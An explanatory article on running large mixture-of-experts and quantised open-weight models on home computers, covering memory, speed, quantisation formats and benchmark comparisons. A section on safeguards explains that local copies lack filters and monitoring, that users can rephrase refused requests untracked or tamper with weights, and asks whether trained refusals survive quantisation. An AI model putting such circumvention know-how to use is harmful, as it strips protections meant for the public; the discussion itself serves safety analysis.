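# Running large mixture-of-experts models on consumer hardware: cost, quantisation and the durability of safeguards

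## What does running an open-weight model at home involve?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that a model multiplies and adds to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts these numbers, and the finished model is essentially a very large file of them. Anyone with the file and a computer with enough memory can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture for a Harvard course on AI safety, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. He also distinguishes them from models like Claude and GPT, which customers can reach only through the company's servers. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023.

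For a long time, home computers could run only small models, but two techniques have raised that limit. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a small share of its parameters for each word it writes, and quantisation rounds the weights so that they can be stored in fewer bits. Mori Shige (2026), in *I tried to organize the state of local LLMs*, dates the shift to the first half of 2026. In January, most of the models that people ran at home still used all their parameters for every word. By July, nearly all the new ones were MoE models, and developers were routinely releasing heavily quantised copies themselves.

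### One request, step by step

One example is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, running on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. Mori Shige measured this combination in July 2026.

The user first downloads the weights, which happens once, and a free program such as Ollama or llama.cpp copies them from disk into memory. The model has 35 billion parameters. At sixteen bits each, a common format for published weights, they would fill about 70 GB. A quantised copy at roughly four bits per weight takes 23 GB, which is the difference between needing a special machine and fitting on one high-end graphics card. (The rounding has a price in quality, and the price depends on how it is done.)

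When the user types a question, the program cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The model then reads the prompt, a step called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the processor can work on many of them at once. For each token, the model computes intermediate results that every later token will need, and the program stores them in the KV cache so that they don't have to be computed again. The cache grows with the length of the text, so a long document takes up memory on top of the weights. Developers work hard to shrink it. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the new DeepSeek model needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor.

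The model then generates the reply one token at a time, a phase called decode. It produces a probability for every possible next token, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each token depends on the one before, so the model can't start on later tokens early. At every step the processor has to fetch the weights it needs from memory again, so memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes per second that the processor can read, usually limits the speed. The DGX Spark generated about 76 tokens per second with this model, far faster than anyone reads. On a Mac mini with 16 GB, a smaller Google model, Gemma 4 12B, reached about 11 tokens per second, which Mori Shige still found fast enough to read along with.

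How much the processor must fetch depends on the type of model. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In an MoE model, many of the layers contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. Alibaba's newest model of this size, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, reports that it has 256 experts, of which the router picks 8 for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The next token may need a different eight, so all 256 must stay available. The total number of parameters therefore largely determines how much memory an MoE model needs, while the number of active parameters, those that process any one token, largely determines how fast it generates text. The "35B-A3B" in the model's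 name means 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones.

A model can use fewer parameters to read a token than to write one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 40 layers in two halves. According to vLLM's deployment guide, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, only the first half runs during prefill, when the model reads the prompt. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

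A model runs locally when its weights are loaded into the memory of the user's own computer. Torres (2026) points out in *Google's New Gemma 4 12B AI Model Is Built for Laptops* that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini web app send each question to a remote server, whereas a model on the laptop needs no internet connection and the data stays on the machine. Connecting the model to a web search tool, for instance, gives this up. An app installed on a home computer can still use a remote model. LM Studio, a popular program for running local models, also sells access to models on its own servers, including the very large GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to LM Studio's *GLM-5.3* page.

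### Two kinds of safeguard

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. There are two kinds of safeguard, and one holds up much better than the other when someone runs the model at home.

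Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer shows the model examples of such requests with suitable refusals, or rewards it for declining, and the training adjusts the model's weights. The same weights hold the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so the tendency to decline comes with the download and needs no separate component. A freshly downloaded model on a laptop with no internet connection will still decline many of the requests it would decline on its developer's website.

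System-level safeguards are separate from the model's weights. They include filters that check prompts before they reach the model and replies before they reach the user, monitoring for patterns of misuse across many conversations, and the power to close accounts. All of these need an operator between the user and the model.

A hosted service can block a dangerous request in several ways. A filter may stop it before it reaches the model, the model may refuse, or a second filter may withhold the answer. The service may also close the account of a user who keeps trying. A local copy has only the model's own refusal, and the user can rephrase the request as often as they like without anyone keeping track. The user can also tamper with the model, that is, change its weights or internal activity so that it behaves differently, which no customer of a hosted service can do to the company's copy.

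DeepSeek's terms of service govern its hosted platform, but it releases the downloadable V4 weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify, sell and redistribute them as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. Some other developers attach conditions. Lambert lists acceptable-use policies for Meta's Llama models, among others, and adds that many of these custom terms have not been tested in court. Such a policy may deter a business with lawyers, but it does not technically prevent anyone from using the downloaded weights in ways it prohibits.

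An open-weight model can still have system-level safeguards, depending on who operates the computer it runs on. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, such as the cloud provider Vultr, which documents GLM-5.3 and a smaller sibling for its customers. A host can filter and monitor as strictly as any developer does, or hardly at all.

### Released copies stay released

A company can withdraw a model it hosts within an afternoon. 刘 reported DeepSeek's announcement that, from noon on 14 September 2026, it would answer every request for its older V4-Pro model with the newer V4.1-Flash. Customers of the hosted service lost access to V4-Pro, but anyone who had downloaded the weights still had them, under a licence that allows further copies.

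If a developer discovers that a released model gives dangerous answers to a certain kind of question, it can publish a better version, but copies already downloaded stay the same, and people who want those answers have little reason to replace them. Google's terms for the first three generations of its open Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely, according to Lambert. Google probably could not have exercised that right over a file on a disconnected disk, and it moved to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with Gemma 4.

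Users can also modify a model and publish their own version. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the download page for Qwen4-35B-A3B includes ready-made instructions that a user can paste into a coding agent to train the model further on other data, or to make a four-bit version, and then publish the result as a new model. These modifications are ordinary and useful, but they mean that many versions the developer neither made nor checked are in circulation soon after a release.

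### The main families in late 2026

Six model families come up often in discussions of running models locally: GLM from Z.ai, Kimi from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Qwen from Alibaba, gpt-oss from OpenAI and Gemma from Google. The first four developers are Chinese. Not every model in these families has open weights. Alibaba, for example, keeps its largest model, Qwen4-Max, on its own servers.

The best open-weight models perform close to the level of the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a common index and found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. But K3.1 Pro is too large to run at home. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, and K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training K3 further,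 has the same number. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, calculated that the files take about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per weight, and warned readers of the Chinese site IT之家 that a model they can download may be far beyond what they can run.

In the table, "home machine" means a single computer with up to 128 GB of memory, the limit that Mori Shige uses. The memory figures assume four bits (half a byte) per parameter and exclude the KV cache; real files tend to be somewhat larger. The parameter counts for gpt-oss come from OpenAI's August 2025 model card.

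| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Small enough for a home machine? | Parameter counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | No (1,400 GB) | 问舟 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | No (about 377 GB) | LM Studio |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion of lookup memory | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | No (about 374 GB) | vLLM |
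| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | Not at four bits (160 GB) | Vultr |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | Yes, with 128 GB and fewer than four bits per weight | DeepSeek |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | Yes, with 128 GB | OpenAI |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion, plus 20.5 billion of lookup memory | 3.8 billion | Yes, on one graphics card | Faisal |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion | 4 billion | Yes, with 24 GB | Mori Shige |
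| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | Yes, with 16 GB | OpenAI |
| Gemma 4 12B (dense) | 12 billion | 12 billion | Yes, on a 16 GB laptop | Mori Shige |

Published parameter counts for a model can differ. For GLM-5.3, SemiAnalysis counted 753 billion parameters in the files of the model it is built on, while Z.ai's headline figure for the same line of models is 744 billion. Hugging Face lists Qwen4-35B-A3B at 57 billion parameters. Almost all of the difference is a large table, indexed by short runs of tokens, that the figure in the name excludes. 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) gives the model about 3 billion active parameters, while Faisal gives 3.8 billion. According to the same Chinese news report, the quantised version runs on a single consumer graphics card, so these differences don't change the verdict in the fourth column. But a buyer who chooses a computer by the parameter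 count in a model's name may get one that is too small.

The most interesting row is probably DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model of 284 billion parameters that fits on a desktop computer a private person can buy, if its weights are rounded severely enough. A local copy comes with no filter or monitor. The practical questions are how much it costs to run, how slow it is, and how much quality the rounding removes. The safety questions are whether the refusals trained into the weights survive the rounding, and how long they last against a user who wants to remove them.

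## Why do active parameters set the speed and total parameters the memory?

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in December 2023, a token enters every layer as a list of 4,096 numbers. An attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. A dense model has one feed-forward network in each layer, while Mixtral has eight, called experts.

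### One token in one layer

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, set out the procedure. The router multiplies the token's numbers by a small matrix, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores (two, in Mixtral) and discards the rest. A function called softmax converts the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to one. The chosen experts then process the token, and the layer adds their outputs in proportion to the weights. With x for the token's numbers, Eᵢ for expert i, sᵢ for its score and y for the result:

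y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Both sums include only the k chosen experts. If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, their experts get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The other six experts get a weight of zero, and the whole saving comes from the processor being able to skip them. In models with shared experts, the layer also adds those experts' outputs, regardless of the router's scores.

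The published dimensions of Mixtral are enough to work out its size. Each expert has about 176 million parameters, while the router beside it has about 33,000. Eight experts in each of 32 layers come to 45.1 billion. Attention, and the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, add 1.6 billion, for a total of 46.7 billion. One token uses a quarter of the expert parameters and nearly all of the rest, which makes 12.9 billion. (The name suggests 8 × 7 = 56 billion, but only the feed-forward networks come in eight copies.) Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives the general approximation, where N is the number of routed experts:

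active parameters ≈ always-used parameters + (k/N) × routed-expert parameters

A developer can therefore raise N, hold k fixed, and get a bigger model that does almost the same amount of computation per token. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how best to configure experts, puts the extra computation for a larger pool of experts at close to nothing, but each added expert takes up memory.

### Why the idle experts must stay in memory

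Mixtral uses little more than a quarter of its parameters for any one token, but keeping only that quarter in memory is not enough, because the router selects experts again for every token in every layer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts in each of its 36 layers and uses four at a time, which allows more than ten million combinations per layer. If the router selected experts at random, a 100-token reply would use about 96% of the experts in every layer.

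Real routers are somewhat more predictable than that. Jiang and colleagues counted how often Mixtral gave two consecutive tokens the same top-ranked expert. The rate was about 14% in the first layer, barely above the 12.5% expected by chance, and 24 to 28% in a middle layer. A program can therefore gain some speed by keeping recently used experts in fast memory, but even in the middle layer the top expert changes about three times in four.

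A user also cannot keep only the experts for one subject. Jiang and colleagues looked for specialisation by topic in Mixtral and found that it used almost the same mix of experts for biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Mixtral has a few large experts, and a model with hundreds of small ones may divide its work differently. Even then, the user would have to know in advance which experts a conversation will never need, and a wrong guess would damage the answers.

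### The ceiling on decode speed

While a model writes a reply for one person, the processor does very little with each weight. It fetches the weight, does one multiplication and one addition, and moves on to the next. *metalSPARSE* (2026), which describes a faster method of multiplication for Apple's chips, states the condition formally. If a task needs less arithmetic per byte than the processor could perform in the time it takes to fetch a byte, then the task can't finish faster than the bytes arrive. That gives an upper limit on speed:

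tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A laptop with Apple's M4 Max chip has up to 128 GB of memory and, according to *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026), a bandwidth of 546 GB/s. A dense model of 70 billion parameters at about four bits per weight reads roughly 40 GB for every token, so it can't exceed 14 tokens per second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, puts the actual speed at 8 to 12.

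gpt-oss-120b has more total parameters than that but only 5.1 billion active ones. At 4.25 bits each they would occupy 2.7 GB, for a ceiling of about 200 tokens per second. This calculation is common and too generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), only the expert weights use 4.25 bits, and the size of the published file fits only if the rest use sixteen. Each token needs about 3.6 billion expert parameters (1.9 GB) and 1.5 billion others (3.1 GB). The true read is about 5 GB and the ceiling about 110 tokens per second. The Hugging Face article reports 40 to 60.

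Users of oMLX, a program for running models on Macs, publish their own measurements. The *gpt-oss-120b-MXFP4-Q8* page gives 75 tokens per second on an M4 Max after a short prompt. The build's name suggests that the non-expert weights are stored at eight bits each, which would reduce the data read per token to about 3.5 GB. For comparison, oMLX's *Qwen3.6-27B* page covers a dense model on the same chip.

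| Model on an M4 Max (546 GB/s) | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 70B | 40 GB | 14 | 8–12 | 59–88% |
| Dense Qwen3.6-27B | 15 GB | 36 | 28.8 | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b, as released | 5 GB | 110 | 40–60 | 36–55% |
| gpt-oss-120b, other weights at eight bits | 3.5 GB | 155 | 75 | 48% |

The MoE model is much faster than either dense one, but it gets only about half of what its bandwidth would allow.

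### Where the rest of the time goes

Memory bandwidth limits how fast dense models decode. *FusionML* (2026) describes an attempt to speed up Macs by using the main processor alongside the graphics processor. Prompts were read faster, but decoding on an M4 stayed at 7.1 tokens per second because the two processors share one memory, so using both added computing power without adding bandwidth.

Extra memory bandwidth can help an MoE model much less than a dense one. In *Silicon Showdown*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) ran one model of each kind on an M4 Pro with 273 GB/s of bandwidth and an M3 Ultra with 819 GB/s. With the dense Llama 3.3 70B, the M3 Ultra was 2.6 times as fast (13.1 tokens per second against 5.1). With Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, an MoE model with 3 billion active parameters, it was slightly slower than the M4 Pro (49.1 tokens per second against 52.3). At four bits, 3 billion parameters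 occupy 1.5 GB, which the M3 Ultra can read in under 2 milliseconds, but it spent about 20 milliseconds on each token.

Some of the work per token doesn't shrink with the weights, so it matters more as they shrink. The processor must run the router, start a series of small computations in every layer and wait for each to finish. It must also unpack the rounded weights before using them, which *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) found to add significant overhead on Macs at every level of quantisation tested. Javat and Kazakov suspect two further causes, neither of which they tested: the M3 Ultra consists of two chips joined together, which may slow scattered reads, and the M4 Pro has newer cores.

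PCs show a similar loss. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calculates that KTransformers, an established program for running large MoE models from main memory, used about half of the nominal bandwidth of its test machine.

Even among small models, speed falls slightly less with size than the formula implies. *GreenBench* (2026) fitted a curve to speeds measured on a Mac and found that speed is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.85. Doubling a model's size therefore divides its speed by 1.8, while the ceiling predicts 2. For a rough forecast, a buyer could take four fifths of the ceiling for a dense model and half for an MoE model like gpt-oss-120b. Half is far too high for a model with only 3 billion active parameters running on very fast memory.

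### Why reading the prompt is different

During prefill, the processor can read each weight once and apply it to every prompt token that needs it, so the arithmetic grows with the prompt while the amount of weight data read hardly does. *metalSPARSE* calculates that for a dense 16-bit model on Apple's M2 chip, arithmetic becomes the limit on speed once a prompt exceeds about 31 tokens. An MoE model needs a longer prompt to reach that point because each expert receives only some of the tokens (one in 32, on average, in gpt-oss-120b). Wang and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 512 tokens for experts running on a PC's main processor.

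A faster processor therefore speeds up prefill much more than decode. Apple added matrix hardware to the graphics cores of its M5 chip and reported that the first token of a reply arrives up to four times sooner than on the M4. Generation became only 19 to 27% faster, in line with a 28% gain in bandwidth. The larger chips show the same pattern. In oMLX's *gpt-oss-120b-MXFP4-Q8* results, the M5 Max processes a 4,096-token prompt at 1,633 tokens per second, nearly double the M4 Max's 840, but generates tokens only 11% faster.

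Fewer active parameters also mean less arithmetic, so MoE models read prompts faster too. On the M4 Max, gpt-oss-120b reads a prompt of that length more than three times as fast as the dense Qwen3.6-27B, although it takes up more than three times the memory. At the measured rate, the user still waits about 46 seconds for the first word after submitting a 32,000-token prompt.

### Long conversations slow the reply

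To generate each token, the processor reads the KV cache as well as the weights, so generation slows as the cache grows. On the M4 Max, gpt-oss-120b generated 75 tokens per second after a 1,000-token prompt and 30 after a 32,000-token prompt. On the M5 Max, its speed fell to 14 tokens per second at 128,000 tokens.

Added memory traffic, the usual explanation, accounts for only a small part of this slowdown. Peak memory use on the M4 Max was 1 GB higher with the 32,000-token prompt than with the short one. Reading an extra gigabyte takes about 2 milliseconds, but the time per token rose by 20 milliseconds. Most of the loss probably comes from the attention step, which compares the new token with the earlier ones, and from software that does this inefficiently. If so, better software could recover some of the speed on the same machine.

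Extra traffic also slows an MoE model proportionally more than a dense one. Reading another gigabyte per token adds 2.5% to the 40 GB that a dense 70B model reads, but about 29% to the 3.5 GB that this build of gpt-oss-120b reads.

### Why a lone user gains most

A dense model can serve several conversations with one pass over its weights, since they all use the same weights. In an MoE model, the experts needed vary between conversations. If experts were selected at random, eight simultaneous conversations on gpt-oss-120b would need about 29 experts per layer, instead of the four needed for one. The processor then has to read several times as much data for each step, which slows every reply.

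On the M4 Max, eight simultaneous requests to gpt-oss-120b produced only twice the total output of one, so each reply ran at a quarter of its normal speed. Dense models on a laptop also slow down when shared, and four requests to Qwen3.6-27B gave about twice the output of one. Simultaneous requests together activate more experts, which Wang and colleagues describe as a central difficulty for small shared machines. The problem doesn't affect someone using a computer alone, and a large service has enough simultaneous requests to keep all the experts busy.

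### How sparse have models become?

Developers have used the freedom to add experts. The table gives the share of parameters that each model uses for one token.

| Model | Year | Total | Active | Active share | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 27.6% | Jiang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% | Li |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | Li |
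| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Moonshot AI |

The share of parameters used for each token fell steeply until 2025 and has since levelled off. Other large models of 2026 have similar shares. The Korean model A.X K2 uses 4.8% of its parameters, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses 4.3%.

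Singh, in *Are Open Models Really Crossing the Frontier, or Just Getting Expensive?*, gives a lower figure of 1.8% for Kimi K3, but that is the share of experts used (16 of 896, according to Moonshot AI), not the share of parameters. The share of parameters is higher because every token also uses the attention parameters and any shared experts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, warns against confusing the two. NVIDIA (2026) confirms the 104 billion active parameters on its page for the model. Kimi K3 uses a smaller share of its experts than Kimi K2 did (1.8% against 2.1%) but a larger share of its parameters.

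Adding experts makes sense for a developer with a data centre. According to Li, Moonshot found that greater sparsity improved quality at a fixed number of active parameters. The makers of A.X K2 increased the routed experts from 192 to 256 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion, which gave them a larger model for about the same computation. A home user needs more memory to hold the added experts and gets no extra speed from them.

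A model that activates only a small share of its parameters can still be slow. Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would occupy more than 50 GB at four bits. On a hypothetical machine with enough memory and the M4 Max's bandwidth, it would generate at most about ten tokens per second, fewer than a dense 70B model could.

### What does each number contribute to quality?

Comparisons between MoE and dense models are more informative when both come from the same company and generation, since models from different companies also differ in training data and methods. In April 2026 Alibaba released both the MoE model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a dense Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion parameters. It had made the same pair for Qwen3.5, and Google's Gemma 4 family has a similar one. The scores below come from Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* announcement and its announcement of the MoE model. SWE-bench Verified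 tests models on fixing real software bugs, Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench on tasks for AI agents, and GPQA on graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Qwen3.6 27B (dense) | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | Qwen3.5 27B (dense) | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Gemma 4 31B (dense) | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 52.0 | 17.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.3 | 51.5 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 42.9 | 34.2 |
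| SkillsBench | 48.2 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 4.4 | 23.6 | 12.3 |
| GPQA | 87.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 82.3 |

The dense model scores higher in every comparison. On science questions its lead is at most two points, even though the Qwen MoE models use a ninth as many parameters per token. On SkillsBench the lead is 11 to 23 points. Perhaps small weaknesses add up over a task with many steps, though these scores don't test that. Alibaba ran the software tests with its own tools, which may not suit Google's models, so Gemma's score of 17.4 deserves some caution.

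Another developer's MoE and dense models had closer scores. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open-source models, compares a 36-billion-parameter MoE model with 4 billion active parameters against a dense 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The MoE model scored within a few points of the dense one on every benchmark.

Comparing the two gpt-oss models helps show what total size contributes. The larger has 5.6 times the total parameters of the smaller but only 1.4 times the active parameters. At the highest reasoning setting and without tools, they score almost the same on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (92.5% and 91.7%), but the larger model does better on GPQA (80.1% to 71.5%) and on a set of hard medical conversations (30.0% to 10.8%). OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge-heavy tests to its size. This fits a common view that total parameters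 store knowledge, while reasoning skill depends more on training and on the computation done per token.

Training can affect a model's performance more than either parameter count. Qwen3.6-27B beats Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a previous-generation model with fifteen times its total parameters, on all four coding benchmarks that Alibaba highlights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, points out that the smaller model's published files take 55.6 GB and the larger model's take 807 GB. The previous generation's dense 27B model was already within about a point of the 397B model on SWE-bench Verified, but it trailed by 11 points on Terminal-Bench.

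Of the two Qwen3.6 models, the dense one needs less memory to run at home, taking 15 GB at four bits against 19 GB for the mixture-of-experts model. It also scores higher on the general index that *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* uses, at 46 against 43. But the computer has to read about nine times as much data for every token the dense model generates. On a machine with slow memory, the dense model may therefore produce text more slowly than the user reads, while the mixture-of-experts model keeps up.

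## How does quantisation shrink a model, and what quality does it cost?

The 15 GB copy of Qwen3.6-27B has as many weights as the 55.6 GB original that Alibaba published, but stores each one in fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values, a 4-bit weight only 16 and a 2-bit weight only four. Typical weights are much larger in some parts of a model than in others, so quantisation programs divide the weights into small blocks and fit the available values to each block separately.

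### Rounding one block by hand

Q4_0, one of the oldest formats in llama.cpp, works on blocks of 32 weights. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, sets out the arithmetic. Each block gets one scale, s, and every weight w in the block becomes a whole number q from −8 to 7. To use the weight, the program multiplies the whole number by the scale:

q = round(w ÷ s), and the restored weight is s × q

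The table shows this procedure applied to six weights. The largest in magnitude is −0.80, and dividing it by −8 gives a scale of 0.1. Two bits can represent only the whole numbers −2, −1, 0 and 1, so the scale has to be 0.4.

| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Restored | Stored at 2 bits | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| −0.80 | −8 | −0.80 | −2 | −0.80 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.40 |
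| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| −0.26 | −3 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.40 |
| 0.48 | 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 |

The average error is 0.025 at four bits and 0.075 at two. At two bits, 0.33 and 0.48 also round to the same number. As a rule of thumb, removing one bit doubles the gap between neighbouring values, which quadruples the average squared error.

A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole block. Without the −0.80, the largest weight here would be 0.48 and the scale could be 0.06. Smaller blocks limit this effect, but they need more scales, and scales take up space. With one 16-bit scale per block, Q4_0 uses

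(32 × 4 + 16) ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits per weight

Many server builds use groups of 128 weights instead, which reduces the storage needed for the scale from half a bit per weight to an eighth of a bit.

### The GGUF formats

Q4_1, a close relative of Q4_0, adds an offset to each block so its 16 values can cover a range that isn't centred on zero. The offset adds half a bit per weight. The k-quants, a later family, save that space by rounding the scales and offsets as well as the weights. In Q4_K, a super-block of 256 weights contains eight groups of 32. Each group has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, and two 16-bit numbers for the whole super-block convert these back to their real size. The total, including the offsets, is 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0.

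Most published files mix several formats, so the number in a file's name is only a rough guide to its size. Kurt gives 3.44 bits per weight for the format Q3_K_S, but his file in that format averages 3.64 because llama.cpp stores some parts of the model at higher precision. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) lists larger gaps. One file with "3.00" in its name averages 3.77 bits per parameter, and one with "Q2" averages 2.85.

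At around two bits per weight, rounding each weight separately leaves too few values to choose from, so the i-quants round weights in groups. In IQ2_XXS, an 8-bit index selects one of 256 permitted patterns for the magnitudes of eight weights, and seven more bits record their signs (the eighth sign follows from the others). Including scales, the format uses 2.06 bits per weight. The table omits most possible patterns, but those it contains fit typical weights much better than the four fixed values that two bits would otherwise allow.

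An importance matrix improves a build without making it larger. The person making the build runs sample text through the original model and records how large the inputs to each weight tend to be. An error in a weight that multiplies large inputs changes the output more, so the quantisation program rounds those weights more carefully and accepts larger errors elsewhere. The *DeepSeek V4 Flash* model card for one such build reports, without giving scores, that an importance matrix made from chat text restored tool calling and instruction following that plain rounding to about two bits had damaged.

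The maker's choice of sample text affects which abilities survive in the build. Unsloth (2026), a company whose quantised builds are among the most popular, noticed that builds tuned on Wikipedia text got misleadingly good results on tests made from Wikipedia text. Kim tuned the scales of a 2-bit file on coding sessions alone, and it scored 77.3% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Adding general prompts raised the score to 86.0%, against 97.7% for the original model.

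### AWQ, GPTQ and models trained in four bits

AWQ and GPTQ are other methods of rounding finished models, mostly to four bits and for graphics cards. Both also use sample text. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far. Before rounding, AWQ scales up the weights that multiply the largest inputs. It scales those inputs down by the same factor, so the rounding error on those weights affects the output less. Lee (2025) found that AWQ tends to preserve accuracy better than GPTQ.

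A build can also fail for reasons unrelated to the method. The blogger desigeek (2026) tested copies of Qwen3.6-27B on a server with eight graphics cards. One GPTQ build loaded normally but answered every prompt with punctuation. An AWQ build solved 30 of 34 coding exercises within two attempts, while the 16-bit original solved 24. This is weak evidence that rounding helps, because chance alone can change the score by several exercises. An 8-bit build solved 29 exercises in one run and 26 in another with apparently identical settings.

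Developers can avoid much of the loss by rounding during training, while the model can still adapt. OpenAI did this with the experts of gpt-oss, using a format called MXFP4. The model card *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A16 G128 GPTQ iMatrix* lists the format's permitted values as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with their negatives. They are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. Each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which gives the 4.25 bits per weight used in the earlier speed calculations. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* points out that the laptop copy and the hosted one have the same weights, because OpenAI released gpt-oss in this form.

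Google trained versions of its Gemma 3 models for the Q4_0 format in a similar way. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared them with ordinary Gemma 3 models rounded to Q4_0 after training. Rounding still changed many next-token choices in the specially trained models, but only 55 to 77% as many as in the ordinary ones.

### Why MoE models tolerate uneven rounding

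Routed experts make up 96% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, according to Unsloth. The remaining 4% includes attention and the shared experts, which process every token. An error there affects everything the model writes, while an error in a routed expert affects only the tokens sent to it. It therefore makes sense to store the routed experts at much lower precision than the rest. Server builds follow the same principle less aggressively. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) ran its experiments on a copy of Kimi K2 with routed experts at four bits and attention and shared experts at sixteen.

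The V4-Flash build that fits on a 128 GB laptop comes from a programmer known as antirez. Each expert consists of three matrices, and he stored two of them in IQ2_XXS and one in Q2_K, for an average of about 2.25 bits per weight. Attention, the shared experts and the output layer have eight-bit weights, and the router has sixteen. The *DeepSeek V4 Flash DS4 GGUF* page gives the exact size of the file, 86.72 billion bytes, which works out as

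86.72 billion × 8 ÷ 284 billion = 2.44 bits per weight

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists the same file at 80.8 GB, but that figure is in gibibytes (units of 1.074 billion bytes). Reading it as gigabytes would give 2.3 bits per weight, which is too low.

The table compares this build with others of the same model. The lossless copy's size comes from Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF* page, and the sizes of the three builds in the middle come from another maker's page of the same name.

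| Routed experts | Everything else (mostly) | File size | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4, as DeepSeek released them | 16 bits | 162 GB | 4.56 |
| Q3_K | Q6_K | 125 GB | 3.52 |
| IQ3_XXS | Q6_K | 112 GB | 3.15 |
| Q2_K | Q6_K | 97 GB | 2.73 |
| IQ2_XXS and Q2_K (antirez) | Q8_0 | 87 GB | 2.44 |

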